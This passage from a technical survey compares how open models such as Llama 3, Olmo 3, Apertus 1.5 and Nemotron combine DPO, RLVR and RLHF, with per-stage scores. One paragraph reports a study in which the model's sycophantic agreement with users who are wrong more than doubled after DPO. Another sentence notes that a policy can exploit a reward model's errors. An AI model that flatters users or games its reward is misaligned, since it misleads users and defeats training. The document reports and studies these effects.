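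| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Allen Institute for AI | SFT, DPO, RLVR | A large model's response over a small model's |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | NVIDIA | SFT, RLVR, RLHF | – |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | JetBrains | SFT, RLVR | No preference stage |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (2026) | Project Apertus | SFT, RLVR, online DPO, charter training | Its own new responses, scored by a Qwen model |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | Project Apertus | SFT, RLVR, offline DPO, online DPO | Other models' responses, then its own |

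### Why Meta chose DPO for Llama 3

DPO didn't exist when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, so OpenAI's use of PPO isn't evidence that it preferred PPO to DPO. Mixtral-Instruct, from Mistral AI, and Zephyr were early examples of open models that went straight from SFT to DPO.

Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 after also trying PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests such as IFEval, which checks whether responses obey precise instructions. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so outsiders can't judge how well Meta tuned PPO.

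Meta's version of DPO was also far from one pass over a fixed dataset. Each of its six rounds had these steps:

1. People compared responses from Meta's latest models, with two different models answering each prompt.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. The best current model wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked one for SFT.
4. After SFT, Meta ran DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

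Llama 3 kept the reward model and dropped only the reinforcement learning. New comparisons kept the DPO pairs close to the policy's current outputs, much as in semi-online training, except that people judged the responses. Meta's preference for DPO is good evidence for this expensive version of the method, but much weaker evidence for DPO on a public dataset that other models generated a year earlier.

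Meta also added the SFT loss on the chosen responses to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, partly to prevent likelihood displacement. It left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss because they appear in both responses, so the loss would push their probability up and down at once. With those tokens included, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. Meta trained only on pairs in which the annotator had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better".

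### DPO first, then reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute had found no advantage for PPO over DPO on general preferences, so it trained Tülu 3 on those with DPO and then used PPO for RLVR. It trained its next model family, OLMo 2, in the same order, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the RLVR stage improved results at both model sizes tested. The institute released checkpoints from each stage of OLMo 2 7B's training, and *Represented but misread* (2026) used them to track how the model changed from SFT to DPO to RLVR.

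A good argument for dividing the work this way is that a program for checking sums or running tests leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit than a reward model does. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), JetBrains gives a similar reason for using RLVR instead of RLHF. Every prompt in its training data can be checked unambiguously, so it didn't need a reward model, whose noise could dominate the updates. This reason applies only to developers willing to limit training to checkable prompts.

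In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) keep Tülu 3's order of training stages but use DPO for a different purpose, to improve reasoning. For the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, they built 200,000 preference pairs without asking any person or model which response was better. Every chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The idea, called delta learning, is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when imitating the better one no longer helps.

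They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter SFT model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered the average to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that its responses were weaker than the data already used to train the 7B model. DPO on the pairs raised the average from the original 70.3 to 72.9, so the rejected responses clearly carried useful information. But the label on each pair records only which model was larger, so the gain isn't evidence that DPO learns human preferences well.

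For the chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, its developers added preference pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Using newer models to write the responses brought no improvement over the old OLMo 2 preference data (an average score of 55.4, compared with 55.5). Nearly all the newer models were good, so the chosen and rejected responses were too alike. Adding responses from weaker models and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Mixing in the delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4, compared with 51.9 for the SFT model.

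### What each stage added to Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues also ran the reasoning recipe with and without each stage, which few developers do. The scores are from single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
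| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO added 2.6 points on its own and 2.2 points when RLVR followed, so neither stage made the other redundant. DPO helped more with code, and only RLVR helped with following precise instructions. DPO's 0.8-point lead over RLVR is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves, because it could be noise and because DPO learned from a much stronger model's responses, while RLVR learned from scores on the policy's own responses.

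DPO may also make the later GRPO stage easier. After DPO, the model was more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. GRPO provides no training signal on a prompt when every attempt fails, so a model that sometimes succeeds can learn from more prompts.

The division of labour is easier to see in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
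|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced the whole gain on AlpacaEval 2, and reinforcement learning then lowered the score by ten points. On AIME, DPO nearly tripled the score, but the reinforcement learning that followed produced most of the gain.

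Olmo 3's Instruct models are trained on general preferences in both stages, first offline on preference pairs and then online with a language model as judge. General chat made up 29% of the prompts in reinforcement learning, and the judge scored the responses to them, sometimes against a reference answer. Ettinger and colleagues had reason to include these prompts, because training on precise instructions alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, whereas a mixture of tasks kept both high.

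The averages don't show that the preference stage made Olmo 3 7B more likely to agree with users when they were wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured this sycophantic agreement at each stage of training. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less of it than training only on the delta-learning pairs, which suggests that the data is at least part of the cause.

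### Reinforcement learning first, then DPO

Project Apertus, a public effort led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, reversed the order. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage whose rewards all come from checking or running the model's output, followed by DPO to improve truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following.

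The team used only online DPO for the 8-billion-parameter model. The model generated 12 responses to each prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored them for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. The same method made the 70-billion-parameter model's responses short and brittle, so the team first ran offline DPO on 245,898 fixed pairs, drawn from the responses of 24 other models, and then online DPO. This fits the suggestion in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* that some models need varied examples from other sources before their own samples become useful.

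The preference stage raised the average on the team's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. Chat scores rose by 8.7 and 25.9 points. Mathematics scores also rose, by 4.1 and 4.8 points, so DPO didn't undo the earlier stage's training. By contrast, Lanchantin and colleagues saw mathematics scores fall sharply when they ran online DPO on general instructions alone. The Apertus prompts included mathematics and code, which probably helped.

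These gains are large for a late stage of training, but they are measured only against an earlier version of the same model. A GRPO run with the same judge and prompts would have shown how much of the improvement was due to DPO. The set-up also wasn't especially simple. Xu, Turki and colleagues trained no reward model, but the judge used 8 of the 24 nodes in the smaller run and 16 of the 144 in the larger one. Each run took less than 12 hours.

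### NVIDIA's return to reward models

NVIDIA's recent recipes also use reinforcement learning to train on general preferences. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three reinforcement learning stages after SFT: a broad mixture of checkable tasks, then software engineering, then RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of interactions. By October, NVIDIA had merged the first and last stages for its next models. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), either a checking program or a reward model scores each sample, depending on the task, and the policy learns from both kinds of score at once.

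NVIDIA reused the reward model from its larger Nemotron 3 Ultra for the RLHF stage of a smaller model for local use, then trained the smaller model with GRPO on tool use and programming (*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, 2026). Reusing a reward model avoids training a new one, which is one of the steps DPO was meant to remove. NVIDIA's choice of RLHF also fits its 2024 comparison at 70 billion parameters, in which REINFORCE clearly performed best.

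Some of the newest training methods fall outside the comparison between PPO-based RLHF and DPO, IPO and KTO. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) supplements reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes responses and learns from several specialised teacher models how to improve them.

PPO has largely disappeared from these recipes. Olmo 3, Apertus 1.5, Mellum 2 and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt all use GRPO or a close variant. Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 also dropped the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues report that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. The penalty matters less when a program checks answers, because the program doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. The case for removing it is weaker for chat prompts that a model judges.

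### IPO and KTO in released models

None of the stages described above uses IPO or KTO. The best-documented KTO models are the ones its inventors, Ethayarajh and colleagues, trained to test it. One of these, a version of Mistral 7B trained on one response per prompt, outperformed Mistral AI's own instruction-tuned version, so KTO can produce a competitive chat model, at least by the standards of early 2024.

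Developers may use KTO more than publications show, because the companies with the most to gain from it, those that collect ratings from their users, tend to publish little about their training. IPO has no comparable advantage in the data it can use, and it performed about as well as DPO when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both, so a developer with a working DPO pipeline has little reason to switch to IPO.

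### Cost, borrowed recipes and missing human labels

Fewer teams chose DPO independently than the number of models trained with it suggests. Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 come from one institute, which reused much of its training recipe from one model to the next. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), from the same project, reuses Olmo 3's DPO data but skips reinforcement learning, because its developers wanted only a preliminary chat model. Project Apertus took its DPO prompts from Olmo 3.

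Budgets and deadlines also shaped the recipes. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, a full search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, while the final reinforcement learning runs took about five days. The team later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and stopped for lack of compute while scores were still rising. It also reused the 7-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning data for the larger model to save time and compute. A team with limited time and compute may keep DPO because it adds a few points with little of either, whether or not a well-tuned RLHF stage would add more.

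Developers of closed models could in principle settle the question, since they have the human labels and the compute to run both methods properly. Outsiders can't settle it from the success of those developers' products, because they can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data, the model's size or the amount of tuning.

The open recipes also provide limited evidence about learning from human feedback. A 35-point gain on AIME shows that reinforcement learning works when a program can check the answer, which is the easiest case for it. Most of the newer DPO stages also rely on labels from other models rather than human judgement. Of the DPO recipes described here, only Llama 3's is known to have used new comparisons made by people, and Meta published no scores for the PPO runs it rejected.
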